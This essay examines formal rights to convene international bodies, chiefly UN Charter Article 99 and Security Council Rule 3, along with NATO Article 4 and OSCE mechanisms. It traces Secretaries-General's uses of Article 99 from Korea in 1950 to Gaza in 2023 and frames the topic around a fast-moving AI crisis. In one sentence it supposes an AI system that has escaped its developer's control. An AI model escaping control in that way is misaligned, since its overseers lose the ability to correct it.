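# Formal rights to convene international bodies: UN Charter Article 99, NATO Article 4 and their use in a fast AI crisis

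## What a right to convene is, and who holds one

On 13 July 1960, UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld wrote to the President of the Security Council to ask for an urgent meeting on the Congo at 8.30 that evening. The Council met at 8.30, according to the official record of its *873rd Meeting* (1960).

Hammarskjöld had used a right to convene, which is the formal power of an official or a state to have an international body meet on a matter they name. Most international bodies meet on a timetable or when enough of their members want to, but a right to convene lets one person or government bring about a meeting alone. The best-known of these rights concern war and peace, and come from the UN Charter of 1945, the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 (NATO's founding treaty) and the rules of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The reasoning behind them is that a threat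 can grow faster than a large group of governments can agree that it deserves a meeting.

To describe a right to convene, one has to specify six things: who may use it (the holder), on what condition (the trigger), which body meets, whether that body must meet or may decline, the deadline for meeting, and what the body can do once it has met.

Under Article 99 of the United Nations Charter, the Secretary-General may bring to the Security Council any matter that "in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. Hammarskjöld could therefore ask for a meeting on the Congo because he thought it was a threat, without first having to persuade anyone else. Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty likewise requires only that a member believe there is a threat.

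Article 99 does not itself oblige the Security Council to meet. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, a website that accompanies a standard book on the Council's practice, locates that obligation in the Council's own rules. Rule 3, in *Chapter I* of the Council's provisional rules of procedure, provides that the President "shall call a meeting" when the Secretary-General acts under Article 99. Practice is looser than that wording. *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, notes that the President consults the other members about whether and when to meet, and may choose not to call a properly requested meeting if the members disagree.

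A time limit is the element most often missing. The only deadline in the Council's rules on calling meetings is that meetings may be no more than fourteen days apart, which is too long for an emergency. The Charter requires every Council member to keep a representative at the UN's seat at all times, so the Council can meet within hours, but nothing guarantees that it will. It met the same evening when Hammarskjöld asked, but took two days to meet after Kurt Waldheim, a later Secretary-General, wrote on 25 November 1979 about the American diplomats held hostage in Tehran.

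The main rights, each with its holder and its trigger, are these:

- Article 99 of the UN Charter: the Secretary-General, on any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace and security.
- Rule 2 of the Security Council's rules: any member of the Council, with no trigger at all.
- Article 35 of the Charter, together with Rule 3: any UN member state, on a dispute, or on a situation that might lead to international friction or give rise to a dispute.
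- Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty: any NATO member, when in its opinion someone threatens the territorial integrity, political independence or security of any member.
- The OSCE's Vienna Document, a set of agreed measures for military openness: any OSCE state, when another state engages in unusual military activity, meaning an unscheduled and militarily significant movement of forces.

Rule 2 may be the most generous of the five in this list. A state with a seat on the Security Council can use it without a threat or dispute, and without stating an opinion about either. By contrast, no single government can summon the UN General Assembly, in which every member state sits, because under Article 20 of the Charter a special session needs a request from the Security Council or a majority of UN members.

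### The bodies that meet

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The presidency rotates each month in English alphabetical order, so the official who receives an urgent letter may represent a country friendly to the sender or one opposed to it.

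Unlike most international bodies, the Security Council can bind states that had no part in the decision. All UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. Once it determines that a threat to the peace exists, it may order states to cut trade, transport or communications with a country, and it may authorise force. Much of what it adopts is weaker than this. According to Security Council Report, a paragraph in which the Council "decides" something is binding, while one in which it "calls upon" states is a recommendation, and one resolution can contain both. The Council has also widened its definition of a threat to the peace well beyond armies crossing borders, to include pandemics, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Its members make a political judgement about whether a given event qualifies.

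The Council votes in two ways. A procedural vote, on how the Council works, needs nine of the fifteen votes, and a permanent member's "no" counts the same as any other member's. Any other decision also needs nine votes, but a "no" from any of the five permanent members vetoes it. An abstention does not. The number of recorded vetoes understates the veto's effect, because sponsors often hold back a draft they expect one of the five to veto, which diplomats call the hidden veto. The Charter limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but Security Council Report dates the last such abstention to June 1960.

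Members used to argue over which kind of vote a question required, and sometimes had to vote on that first. By established practice, they now treat several questions as procedural. Nine members can add an item to the agenda or invite a speaker even if a permanent member objects. They can also call an emergency special session of the General Assembly, which meets at short notice, usually after a veto.

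The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and attends the Security Council's meetings but has no vote there. Article 100 of the Charter forbids the Secretary-General to take instructions from any government. This legal independence is somewhat limited in practice, because the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can veto. The one official with a personal right to convene the Council therefore needs all five to accept the appointment. Sievers and Daws (2026) report in *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99* that all six candidates were asked, during the General Assembly's public dialogues of April and June 2026, how they might be more activist in the post, including through Article 99.

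The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, works differently. Every member has a seat, and according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)* the ambassadors meet at least once a week. Foreign ministers, defence ministers and heads of government meet in the Council less often, and its decisions have the same force at every level. The treaty requires the Council to be able to "meet promptly at any time", but again sets no deadline in hours. The Council does not vote. Members consult until they reach a text that all of them can accept, though NATO concedes that they sometimes agree to disagree. In effect, every member has a veto, even on procedural questions.

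NATO describes this negotiation as generally rapid because members consult so regularly that they often know one another's positions beforehand. That seems right for familiar subjects, but it is less reassuring for a new one, on which governments may not yet have positions. The ambassadors act on instructions from their capitals, so if they met within the hour, they could well still be waiting for those instructions. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* says that the allies will discuss the matter straight away once a member invokes Article 4, but that a joint decision or joint action is only a possibility.

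The OSCE is the loosest of the three organisations. It began in the early 1970s as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, and OSCE's *About us* lists 57 participating states in North America, Europe and Asia. Heads of government meet at occasional summits, and foreign ministers usually meet once a year. The regular body, according to OSCE's *Organizational structure*, is the Permanent Council, which meets weekly in Vienna. With a few exceptions, the states decide by consensus, which the OSCE defines as the absence of any objection. Their decisions are politically but not legally binding, and the organisation has no legal status under international law, according to OSCE's *Status under international law*.

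Membership limits what each body could be used for. The United States belongs to both NATO and the OSCE, Russia belongs only to the OSCE, and China belongs to neither. The Security Council is the only one of the three bodies that includes all three countries, and each of them has a veto there.

### A meeting, an agenda item, a decision, and action

Taking a matter to the Security Council involves four separate steps: getting a meeting, getting the matter onto the agenda, getting a decision, and getting anyone to act on it. Each step can succeed without the next one following. People tend to conflate the four, and the Congo case makes this easy to do because all four happened within about a week.

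A letter from the Secretary-General doesn't always produce a Security Council meeting. In March 1976 Kurt Waldheim wrote to the Council's President, without citing Article 99, that the civil war in Lebanon endangered peace in the wider area. Sievers and Daws found that the Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of that year.

Calling a meeting also doesn't settle what it will be about. The Council first adopts an agenda, and if a member objects and the disagreement can't be resolved, it holds a procedural vote. Security Council Report counted ten procedural votes between 2014 and 2018, seven of them about an agenda item. In July 1960, members disagreed over the agenda but didn't vote on it. Hammarskjöld's letter put a request for UN help on the agenda. The Soviet representative, Sobolev, wanted to add two telegrams in which the Congolese government accused Belgium, the former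 colonial power, of aggression. Hammarskjöld had left them off because the Congolese had addressed them to him and had not mentioned the Council. The American representative, Lodge, objected that the Congo could ask for a meeting itself, and Sobolev dropped the point. The wording mattered because it affected whether the Council was meeting about assistance to a new state or about Belgian aggression. Sobolev's side lost the same argument again when the Council came to vote.

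The Council decided by voting on a Tunisian resolution that called on Belgium to withdraw its troops and authorised Hammarskjöld to provide military assistance. The Soviet Union tried to amend it to condemn Belgium's "armed aggression", but failed. The Council, which then had eleven members, adopted the resolution by eight votes to none. China, France and the United Kingdom, all permanent members, abstained. If any of the three had voted against it, the resolution would have failed, however quickly the Council had met. In December 2023, the Council met on Gaza within two days after Secretary-General António Guterres sent a letter under Article 99, but the United States vetoed a ceasefire resolution that thirteen members voted for.

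Action can stall even after a body has met and adopted resolutions. In the Congo, the UN moved quickly at first. By 20 July, a week after the letter, 3,500 UN troops had arrived, and by the end of the month there were over 11,000, according to *Questions Relating to the Situation in the Republic of the Congo (Leopoldville)* in the UN's yearbook for 1960. Hammarskjöld read the Council's two resolutions as covering the whole country, including Katanga, a province whose leaders had declared secession. UN units were due to enter Katanga on 6 August, but his envoy reported that they would probably meet armed resistance, and the force had no authority to fight its way in. Hammarskjöld cancelled the operation and went back to the Council for clearer instructions.

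A right to convene directly affects whether a body meets. It also gives the holder some influence over the agenda, because whoever writes the letter usually frames the item, and no veto applies to either. It gives no formal control over what the body decides or what states do afterwards, so it is reasonable to ask whether the meeting is worth having. When NATO's members were adopting a resolution on political consultation in 1954, John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, supported it on the understanding that consultation was a means and not an end, and that in a sudden emergency acting mattered more than discussing. That is a fair warning for a state that can deal with the emergency alone. It applies less to the many states that cannot, or to an emergency in which one government's actions depend on what it believes another is about to do.

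### Why the question arises for AI

These rights are of interest in connection with artificial intelligence because, if AI greatly accelerated research, including research on AI itself, events that states now have months to discuss could unfold in days. A weekly meeting in Brussels or Vienna might then come too late, and a government that saw trouble coming might want to meet with the others that same evening. Governments wrote the rights listed above with other dangers in mind, mostly armies, and a holder can use them only if it knows that something is happening.

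## Article 99: what the text says and whether the Council must meet

Under Article 99, which is a single sentence, the Secretary-General "may bring to the attention of the Security Council any matter" that "in his opinion may threaten the maintenance of international peace and security". The wording gives the Secretary-General wide discretion at almost every point, but it does not mention a meeting.

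### The wording

The first "may" makes Article 99 a right, not a duty. *Dag Hammarskjold and U Thant* (Nayar, 1974), a study of how two early Secretaries-General enlarged their office, calls this a "double discretion" because the Secretary-General decides both whether a matter might threaten peace and whether to invoke the article, handle the matter another way or do nothing. Staying silent does not breach Article 99, even if the Secretary-General expects a war.

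"Any matter" is broader than the wording the Charter uses for states, which may bring a "dispute" or a "situation" to the Council under Article 35. A matter does not require opposing parties or a government at fault. An epidemic or an AI system that had escaped its developer's control could qualify, as long as the Secretary-General thought it might threaten international peace. The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht, whom Nayar cites, argued in 1950 that the article also covered human rights violations grave enough to threaten peace. In his view, a government could not object that such violations were a domestic matter, because a threat to international peace is by definition not domestic.

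"In his opinion" means that nobody else has to certify the threat, so the Secretary-General needs no vote, expert finding or consent from the country concerned. The opinion only brings the matter to the Council, whose members are free to disagree.

The second "may", in "may threaten", lowers the threshold further, because it covers dangers that are uncertain or still in the future. On the wording alone, a Secretary-General could write to the Council on the basis of a warning, before anything had happened.

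### How the drafters arrived at it

The Secretary-General of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had a much weaker position. Article 11 of the League's Covenant, reproduced in the University of Oregon's *Twentieth-Century International Organization*, required him to summon the League's Council "forthwith" in a war or threat of war, but only when a member state asked him to. But Schwebel (1994) notes in *The Origins and Development of Article 99 of the Charter* that early drafts of the Covenant would have given him something closer to Article 99, and that the League's first two Assemblies passed resolutions giving him very similar powers. Article 99 was therefore new in 1945 partly because governments put the power into the treaty itself.

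The great powers that drafted the first version of the Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944 gave the Secretary-General this power because, according to Nayar, they seem to have felt that the League suffered from allowing only member states to bring threats before its Council. States often have reasons not to do so, since the country causing the trouble may be an ally, a creditor or a frightening neighbour. Schwebel, in a passage that Nayar quotes, thought the essence of the article was that it provides someone to raise the matters that states find it impolitic to raise.

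The Covenant left the initiative to states, but it required a meeting once a state had asked for one. The Charter's drafters let the Secretary-General take the initiative but dropped that requirement.

At the San Francisco conference of 1945, where governments settled the Charter's final text, delegates considered three changes to the article, all of which Nayar records. One was to make its use compulsory. They decided that the Secretary-General should use the right at his discretion and that it should not be "imposed upon him as a duty". The choice matters because a Secretary-General under a duty could tell an angry government that the Charter left no alternative, whereas with discretion every letter invoking the article is a personal decision, and the government will treat it as one. But a duty would also have been awkward, because any silence would have amounted to a ruling that the matter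 was no threat to peace.

Delegates also considered whether the article should cover the General Assembly as well as the Security Council. Opponents argued that this would conflict with the Council's primary responsibility for peace, and some delegates worried about making the Secretary-General choose between the two bodies. The article stayed limited to the Council. The Secretary-General can raise matters with the Assembly under the Assembly's own rules or in the annual report, but neither includes a power to summon it. The right to convene therefore applies only to the Council, where five states have a veto.

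The conference rejected a proposal to let the Secretary-General raise any violation of the Charter's principles, whether or not it endangered peace. The main limit on "any matter" is therefore that the Secretary-General has to connect an event, however serious, with international peace and security, though the connection may be a matter of opinion.

In December 1945 the Preparatory Commission, which set up the UN's machinery after governments had signed the Charter, described Article 99 as "a quite special right" that went beyond any power previously given to the head of an international organisation. Schwebel considers this slightly exaggerated, given the League's resolutions. The Commission said it could not foresee how the article would work in practice, and warned that using it would demand "the highest qualities of political judgment, tact and integrity". The General Assembly sent this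 passage to the first Secretary-General in February 1946 as guidance. The advice is sensible, but it did not cover when he should write to the Council or what would happen if he did.

### Whether the Council has to meet

The duty to call a Council meeting when the Secretary-General invokes Article 99 comes only from Rule 3, not from the Charter. Writers on the UN often describe an invocation as forcing the Council to meet, which is roughly right in practice but mistaken about the Charter. For example, JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter*, an explainer on the Gaza letter of December 2023, says that António Guterres was able to "compel an emergency meeting" this way.

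The distinction matters because the Council can change its own rules but not the Charter. According to the United Nations' *Provisional Rules of Procedure*, the Council adopted those rules at its first meeting in 1946 under Article 30 of the Charter. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* treats that authority as continuing, so the Council can amend a rule, or suspend it "explicitly or implicitly", whenever enough members agree. Sievers and Daws (2020) apply this to Rule 3 in *In 1976, Waldheim wrote an unpublished letter on Lebanon citing Art. 99*. In their view, the Council would be within its rights not to meet after an Article 99 letter, but would not be if the Charter itself required a meeting.

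The Council can implicitly suspend Rule 3 for an occasion without taking any decision, if the President does not call a meeting and no member insists on one. Sievers and Daws point out that this has happened many times when states outside the Council made requests under the same rule. The comparison with the Secretary-General is only partly convincing. A state that asks for a meeting is usually a party to the dispute, and members may suspect it of wanting an audience, whereas an official who speaks for the whole organisation is harder to ignore. An earlier survey by Sievers and Daws, *Which of the Council's Rules of Procedure have been implicitly modified* (2019), lists rules that practice had eroded, including several deadlines for circulating documents. Rule 3 is not among them, but the list is only partial.

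Hammarskjöld considered the rule binding. In September 1959 he asked to report to the Council on a crisis in Laos but deliberately did not invoke Article 99. According to Nayar, he told the members that if he had invoked it, Rule 3 would have obliged them to hear him, and a substantive issue would have gone onto their agenda. Invoking it would also have required him to judge the facts, and he did not think he had enough of them. Soviet diplomats asked how he could come to the Council without invoking the article, and he later remarked, "I can always ask for less than I am entitled to."

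His view can be reconciled with that of Sievers and Daws. The rule binds the President and gives no single member, permanent or otherwise, a right to stop a meeting. But the members can decline to apply it if enough of them want to, and nobody outside the Council can enforce it. An open vote to suspend the rule would presumably be procedural, so no permanent member could veto it. The members are more likely to agree quietly to do nothing, because then none of them would have to explain a vote.

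Even a meeting does not guarantee that the Council will take up the item. Under the *Provisional Rules of Procedure of the Security Council* (1946), the Secretary-General draws up the provisional agenda and the President approves it, but the members still have to adopt it. In a procedural vote, seven of today's fifteen members could keep the item off by not voting for it. Hammarskjöld believed that the Council would be obliged to accept an item under Article 99. Nayar disagreed because the Council controls its own agenda, but thought it "highly improbable" that members would reject an item explicitly authorized by the Charter.

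The record so far supports Nayar's guess. JURIST counts four formal uses of Article 99, in 1960, 1979, 1989 and 2023, and the Council met each time. But four cases are few, and they are not a random sample, because a Secretary-General who expects the Council to refuse can decide not to write the letter or write a different kind of letter.

### Waldheim's letter on Lebanon

Kurt Waldheim may have done the latter in 1976. On 30 March, during Lebanon's civil war, he sent the Council's President, Thomas Boya of Benin, a letter that the UN never published. Waldheim argued that without a ceasefire the war risked becoming a threat to international peace and security. He ended by saying he believed it was "now incumbent" on him "to draw the attention of the Council" to the situation.

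The letter became public at once. JTA's *Waldheim Issues Appeal to Security Council on Situation in Lebanon*, a news agency report from the same day, noted that he had not directly asked for a meeting and that members were consulting about his letter and a possible meeting. The Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of the year, while the civil war kept getting worse. Syrian forces entered Lebanon on 9 April, ten days after the letter, and Syria accepted an Arab League peacekeeping force on 9 June.

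The Council had time to meet and was doing so regularly. The meeting numbers in a list of past presidencies from United Nations (2020) show that it met seventeen times that March and nine times in April. Any member could also have asked for a meeting on Lebanon under Rule 2. Waldheim left the episode out of both his annual report and his memoirs, which Sievers and Daws attribute to embarrassment at the rebuff.

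Whether the Council set Rule 3 aside here depends on whether the letter named Article 99, and the accounts conflict. In October 2020, Sievers and Daws wrote that Waldheim had explicitly noted his authority under the article. In June 2026, they wrote on the same website that he "did not explicitly cite that Article", though the letter seemed to imply it. JTA reported a UN spokesman as saying that the letter was in accordance with Article 99. This fits either account, because the spokesman could have supplied a legal basis that the letter left out.

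The 2026 account is probably the better one. It quotes the letter's closing sentence and cites the copy in the UN archives. It also fits a contemporary *New York Times* explanation that Sievers and Daws report. Arab governments had made clear that they did not want the UN to "internationalise" Lebanon, and the newspaper suggested that Waldheim had avoided naming Article 99 because doing so would have obliged the Council to meet formally. But the 2020 account is also by specialists who knew that the letter was in the archives, so the question remains open until someone publishes the full text.

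If Waldheim named Article 99, the Council ignored Rule 3 without any visible consequence, and a later Council could do the same. If he did not name it, Rule 3 never applied. If the newspaper was also right about his motives, the episode is evidence that the rule has some force, because Waldheim left the article out of his letter expecting that naming it would lead to a meeting the region's governments did not want. Either way, the Council's silence shows the weakness of a letter whose legal basis is unclear. A Secretary-General who wants a meeting would do better to name the article and ask for the meeting explicitly.

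### The Council's own encouragement

The Council has repeatedly told Secretaries-General that it welcomes such letters. In December 1966 its President said on behalf of all the members that they fully respected the Secretary-General's action in bringing "disturbing developments" to their notice. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019), on Article 99 and early warning, traces a series of later decisions on conflict prevention, beginning with resolution 1366 in 2001, that recognised Article 99's potential. In resolution 2171 (2014), the Council went further and used Article 99's wording to encourage the Secretary-General to bring it any matter that might threaten peace.

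This gives a Secretary-General some political cover. If a government objects to a letter, the Secretary-General can point out that the Council asked for it. It does not change the legal position, because the Secretary-General already had the right and the Council encouraged its use without promising to meet within a day, or at all. The Council could have made such a promise by amending Rule 3, but it has not revised its rules since 1982, when it made Arabic an official language.

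## How often Article 99 was used before 2023, and why so rarely

Secretaries-General have made little use of this encouragement, though counts of the uses of Article 99 vary widely. JURIST's count of four is at the low end. Just Security's *UN Secretary-General Invokes Article 99 in Letter to Security Council on Gaza*, a policy alert from December 2023, reports six explicit uses before the Gaza letter. Sievers and Daws have come across counts of more than a hundred.

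### Why the counts differ

The counts differ because nobody has settled what a use is. A Secretary-General who wants the Council's attention can write to its President, speak at a meeting that a government has called, or pick up the telephone. In each case he can name the article, borrow its wording or do neither. Sievers and Daws suggest asking these questions:

- Did the Secretary-General use the language of Article 99, even without naming it?
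- Did he later describe what he had done as a use of the article?
- Was the matter new to the Council, meaning that it was missing from the Council's list of matters before it?
- Did he ask for a meeting or for some other action?
- Did a state ask for a meeting at the same time?
- Did he approach the Council orally or in writing, and did the UN publish the letter if there was one?

They give no rule for combining the answers, so careful people can ask the same questions and get different totals. The highest counts presumably include every time a Secretary-General raised something on his own initiative. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who held the post from 1992 to 1996, did this so often during the break-up of Yugoslavia that Sievers and Daws say his initiatives are difficult to count.

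A Secretary-General could name Article 99 in his letter, at the meeting or months later, which makes it harder to check whether he did. JURIST's list has three uses before 2023: the Congo in 1960, the hostages in Tehran in 1979 and Lebanon in 1989. None of the three letters mentions Article 99 in the passages that Sievers and Daws quote. Hammarskjöld, who wrote the 1960 letter, named the article when he spoke to the Council that evening. Waldheim referred in 1979 only to his responsibility under the Charter. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, who wrote the 1989 letter, named the article in a report later that year. If only a published letter naming the article counted as a use, there would apparently have been none before 2023.

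Just Security does not list its six cases. They could be JURIST's three plus Korea in 1950, Tunisia in 1961 and East Pakistan in 1971, because the Secretary-General named Article 99 at some point in each of the last three.

### Eight cases from 1950 to 1989

In all three of JURIST's early cases, the Council met on the basis of the Secretary-General's own letter. In the Congo case, Hammarskjöld told the Soviet representative that he had made the request on his own initiative, not on behalf of the Congolese government. Security Council Report's *Article 99 and Providing the Security Council with Early Warning* treats the Congo letter as an implicit invocation, while JURIST counts the episode as a formal use. Both descriptions are fair, since the first fits the letter and the second fits what Hammarskjöld said a few hours later.

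In the Tehran case, Waldheim wrote that in his opinion the crisis "poses a serious threat to international peace and security". The Council met, and a week later, on 4 December 1979, it adopted resolution 457, which called on Iran to release the American diplomats immediately. Iran held them until January 1981. Pérez de Cuéllar sent his letter on 15 August 1989, while artillery was shelling Beirut. It follows Waldheim's so closely that someone on his staff had presumably consulted the earlier letter. The Council met the same day, and its President read out a statement appealing for a ceasefire.

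Pérez de Cuéllar gave two different counts of how often he invoked Article 99. In his 1989 report he called the Lebanon letter his first invocation, but in his memoir he wrote that he had used the procedure on two other occasions. Sievers and Daws think one of these must be January 1987, when he called on Council members to consult, possibly at the level of foreign ministers, about ending the war between Iran and Iraq. He did not name the article or use its wording then. Nobody has identified the other occasion.

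In four more cases, at least one government also asked for a meeting. The United States had already requested the one at which Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, spoke on 25 June 1950, the day North Korea invaded the South. Lie had telegraphed the UN's commission in Korea for a report and passed its reply to the Council. He told the members that the situation threatened international peace, but he did not mention Article 99. Three months later, he told the General Assembly that he had invoked it for the first time on 25 June. Sievers and Daws acknowledge that his claim may seem overstated, but note that he had no precedent to follow.

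Tunisia in 1961 is nearly the opposite, because Hammarskjöld explicitly invoked the article, but at a meeting he had not called. Tunisia had accused France of attacking the city of Bizerte, and the Council met at Tunisia's request on 21 and 22 July. Hammarskjöld opened the second meeting by citing "the obligations of the Secretary-General under Article 99" and appealing for immediate action, ahead of the longer debate. The Council called for a ceasefire that day in resolution 164. The word "obligations" is odd, since the San Francisco conference had deliberately avoided making the article an obligation. He also used the article to press the members to decide, which its text does not mention.

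Cyprus is a weaker case of Article 99 being used. On 16 July 1974, the day after a coup against the island's president, both Waldheim and the Cypriot representative wrote to ask for a meeting, and the Council met that day. But Cyprus was already on the Council's list of matters under consideration, the UN had a peacekeeping force there, and Waldheim's letter only loosely followed the wording of Article 99. Sievers and Daws call the case for counting it "somewhat tenuous", but think it significant that he made his request in a letter meant for publication.

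In September 1980, after Iraq invaded Iran, Waldheim sent the Council a letter that used the language of Article 99 but requested only consultations, which are closed talks among the Council's members. The letter was dated 23 September, and the members held the talks at once. On 25 September he wrote again to suggest that the Council consider the war "with the utmost urgency". It met formally the next day, at the request of Mexico and Norway, and on 28 September it called on both sides to stop using force. The fighting lasted until 1988. Waldheim's wording was close to that of his Tehran letter, yet JURIST counts Tehran as a use of Article 99 and leaves out this case. The main difference seems to be that in 1980 two governments made the formal request for a meeting.

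In July 1971, the Pakistani army was fighting a separatist movement in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and millions of refugees had crossed into India. On 20 July, Secretary-General U Thant sent the Security Council's President a memorandum about the danger along the borders, but did not ask for a meeting. He called the memorandum an "unusual step" because the question was not on the Council's agenda. The memorandum became public only on 3 December, the day India and Pakistan went to war, in a report in which Thant explained that he had kept the President informed "under the broad terms of Article 99".

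Thant's case meets some of the stricter tests. The matter was new to the Council, no state had brought it, and he named the article, although only afterwards. But a confidential memorandum to the President puts no pressure on the other members, who can't insist on a meeting about a document they may not have seen. The Council first met about the crisis on 4 December, four and a half months after the memorandum. Soviet vetoes then blocked calls for a ceasefire, and on 6 December the Council referred the question to the General Assembly.

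| Crisis | Secretary-General's approach | Council met | Article 99 named? | What the Council then did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Statement, 25 June 1950 | 25 June, at US request | Yes, in the General Assembly on 28 September | Called for a ceasefire and North Korean withdrawal the same day |
| Congo | Letter, 13 July 1960 | 13 July | Yes, at the meeting | Authorised military assistance on 14 July |
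| Tunisia | Statement, 22 July 1961 | 21 and 22 July, at Tunisia's request | Yes, in the statement | Called for a ceasefire on 22 July |
| East Pakistan | Memorandum, 20 July 1971 | 4 December | Yes, in a report of 3 December | Referred the question to the General Assembly on 6 December, after vetoes |
| Cyprus | Letter, 16 July 1974 | 16 July; Cyprus also asked | No | Nothing that day; called for a ceasefire on 20 July |
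| Iran (hostages) | Letter, 25 November 1979 | 27 November | No, only "the Charter" | Called for the hostages' release on 4 December |
| Iran and Iraq | Letters, 23 and 25 September 1980 | 26 September, at the request of Mexico and Norway | No | Called for an end to the use of force on 28 September |
| Lebanon | Letter, 15 August 1989 | 15 August | Yes, in a report later that year | Appealed for a ceasefire the same day |

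Whenever the Secretary-General wrote to ask for a formal meeting, the Council met within two days, and in three of the four cases it met the same day. It took between a few hours and nine days to reach a decision. The delay mattered in Cyprus, where Turkish troops were already landing by the time the Council called for a ceasefire.

### Crises in which the Secretary-General held back

The UN had a peacekeeping force in Rwanda when the genocide began in April 1994. In January its commander, Roméo Dallaire, had cabled headquarters about an informant's warning of arms caches and plans to kill Tutsi, but the officials who received the cable did not take it to the Council. According to Security Council Report, a later report on the UN's failure concluded that the organisation needed to get better at analysing information about possible conflicts and responding to it. It is hard to blame Article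 99 for this, because a right to convene is of little use if the holder's own staff do not pass warnings on.

Sri Lanka is a clearer example of restraint. In the last months of its civil war, in 2009, government forces trapped the Tamil Tigers and many civilians on a shrinking strip of coast. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon briefed Council members once, informally, but never formally brought the war to the Council. Security Council Report thinks doing so might have helped get Sri Lanka onto the agenda. An internal UN review later drew a major lesson from the lack of a clear, formal warning, and urged the Secretary-General to make "more regular and explicit use" of Article 99. Ban never formally invoked it before leaving office at the end of 2016.

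António Guterres came closer to using Article 99 in his first year. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked security posts in Rakhine State in Myanmar, and the army responded with a campaign that drove more than 745,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The Council discussed the violence in closed consultations on 30 August, under "Other matters", and adopted nothing. At a meeting the same day to review the month's work, only France mentioned Myanmar.

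On 2 September, Guterres wrote to the Council's President, citing his responsibility to help prevent conflict and warning of a humanitarian catastrophe with "implications for peace and security" beyond Myanmar's borders. He did not name Article 99 or ask for a meeting. Sievers and Daws (2017), in *Writing to the Council about Myanmar, Secretary-General Guterres acts under Article 99*, concluded that he had still used the article, because no other general mandate gives the Secretary-General that responsibility. Three days after publication, Guterres told a journalist, "I didn't invoke formally Article 99". He added that he had officially drawn the Council's attention to the situation, and that people sometimes give formalities too much importance.

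The letter had some effect. On 28 September Guterres briefed the Council at its first public meeting on Myanmar since 2009, and in November the Council adopted a presidential statement, which requires the agreement of all members but is weaker than a resolution. Members remained divided about anything stronger. The public briefing came almost four weeks after the letter, and hundreds of thousands of people fled in that time. A letter that cited Article 99 and asked for a meeting would probably have produced one within days, though a faster meeting might not have changed the army's behaviour. Guterres was right that a letter's substance matters more than its legal label, but without a reference to Article 99 the President had no reason to apply Rule 3.

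He later faced criticism over Ethiopia too. Just Security notes that he could have used Article 99 to highlight the war there but did not.

### Explanations for the restraint

The simplest explanation is that when one country invades another, some government usually asks for a Council meeting before the Secretary-General needs to. The United States did so over Korea, Tunisia over Bizerte, and Mexico and Norway over the Iran-Iraq war. A letter from the Secretary-General then adds publicity and perhaps some authority, but the Council would meet without it. This explains why there are few letters about widely watched wars. It doesn't explain Sri Lanka or the early weeks of the Rohingya crisis, when the governments most interested in each country did not push the Council hard. On Myanmar, neither the United Kingdom, which took the lead on the country, nor the United States proposed any text for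 the Council to adopt after the consultations of 30 August.

Secretaries-General also found easier ways to reach the Council. From the 1990s they routinely raised worsening situations in written reports, closed consultations, letters and monthly lunches with the members, according to Sievers and Daws. In July 1993, Boutros-Ghali wrote that developments at a bridge and an airport in Croatia deserved the Council's urgent attention. He did not name Article 99 or ask for a meeting, but the Council met the next day, with his letter as the only document under the agenda item, and adopted a statement. His successor, Kofi Annan, asked the Council in a June 2003 letter for a multinational force in Liberia, again without naming the article, and the Council authorised one on 1 August.

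Annan said of Article 99, "I myself have never found it necessary to use it." But in April 2002, after Annan had asked to brief Security Council members on the Middle East for the second time in about 72 hours, his spokesman said the request came under Article 99 because Annan had taken the initiative. The spokesman added that Annan and the Council now worked so closely that "it's a phone call and not a formal letter any more". If that is right, Annan used the article regularly, but without formal letters.

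Informal contact is a good substitute for Article 99 only when the members are willing to listen. A phone call leaves no public record, and a President who would rather not call a meeting can let the matter drop. Thant's memorandum had much the same weakness. The growth of informal contact also can't be the whole reason formal uses are rare, because they were rare before it. JURIST's list has three in the UN's first 44 years. At that rate, the 34-year gap between the Lebanon letter and the Gaza letter is long but not astonishing.

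These two explanations probably account for most of the times a Secretary-General did not invoke Article 99. They don't cover the cases in which no government wanted to ask for a Council meeting and quiet approaches had failed or seemed likely to fail. The drafters seem to have intended the article for those cases, and in them the Secretary-General's own position matters more.

A Secretary-General may worry that the Council will rebuff him. It has rarely refused outright to meet, and the plainest example, Waldheim's letter on Lebanon in 1976, may not have named the article. A more realistic fear is that the Council will meet and achieve nothing. Sievers and Daws warn that a Secretary-General may then look ineffectual, and that members may take an invocation as veiled criticism of their own efforts. Publicity can also get in the way of quiet diplomacy. And once a Secretary-General has invoked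 the article for one crisis, people will ask why he did not do so for another, which gives him a reason not to use it at all.

The fear is reasonable, but it partly reinforces itself by keeping Article 99 letters rare, and their rarity is largely what makes an ignored one embarrassing. Secretaries-General make public appeals all the time, and governments ignore many of them without much notice. Sievers and Daws wrote in 2017 that a Secretary-General cannot risk invoking the article very often. That may be true for any one Secretary-General, because the article is already seen as a last resort. If Secretaries-General wrote such letters several times a year, each failure would do less damage, but each letter would also attract less attention. The internal review on Sri Lanka in effect recommended accepting that trade-off, but no Secretary-General has tried it.

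### Dependence on the permanent members

The other personal reason for caution is that any permanent member can veto a Secretary-General's appointment or reappointment. China vetoed Waldheim's bid for a third term sixteen times in 1981, according to the Hindustan Times opinion article *End the UNSC control on picking the next UN chief*. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros-Ghali.

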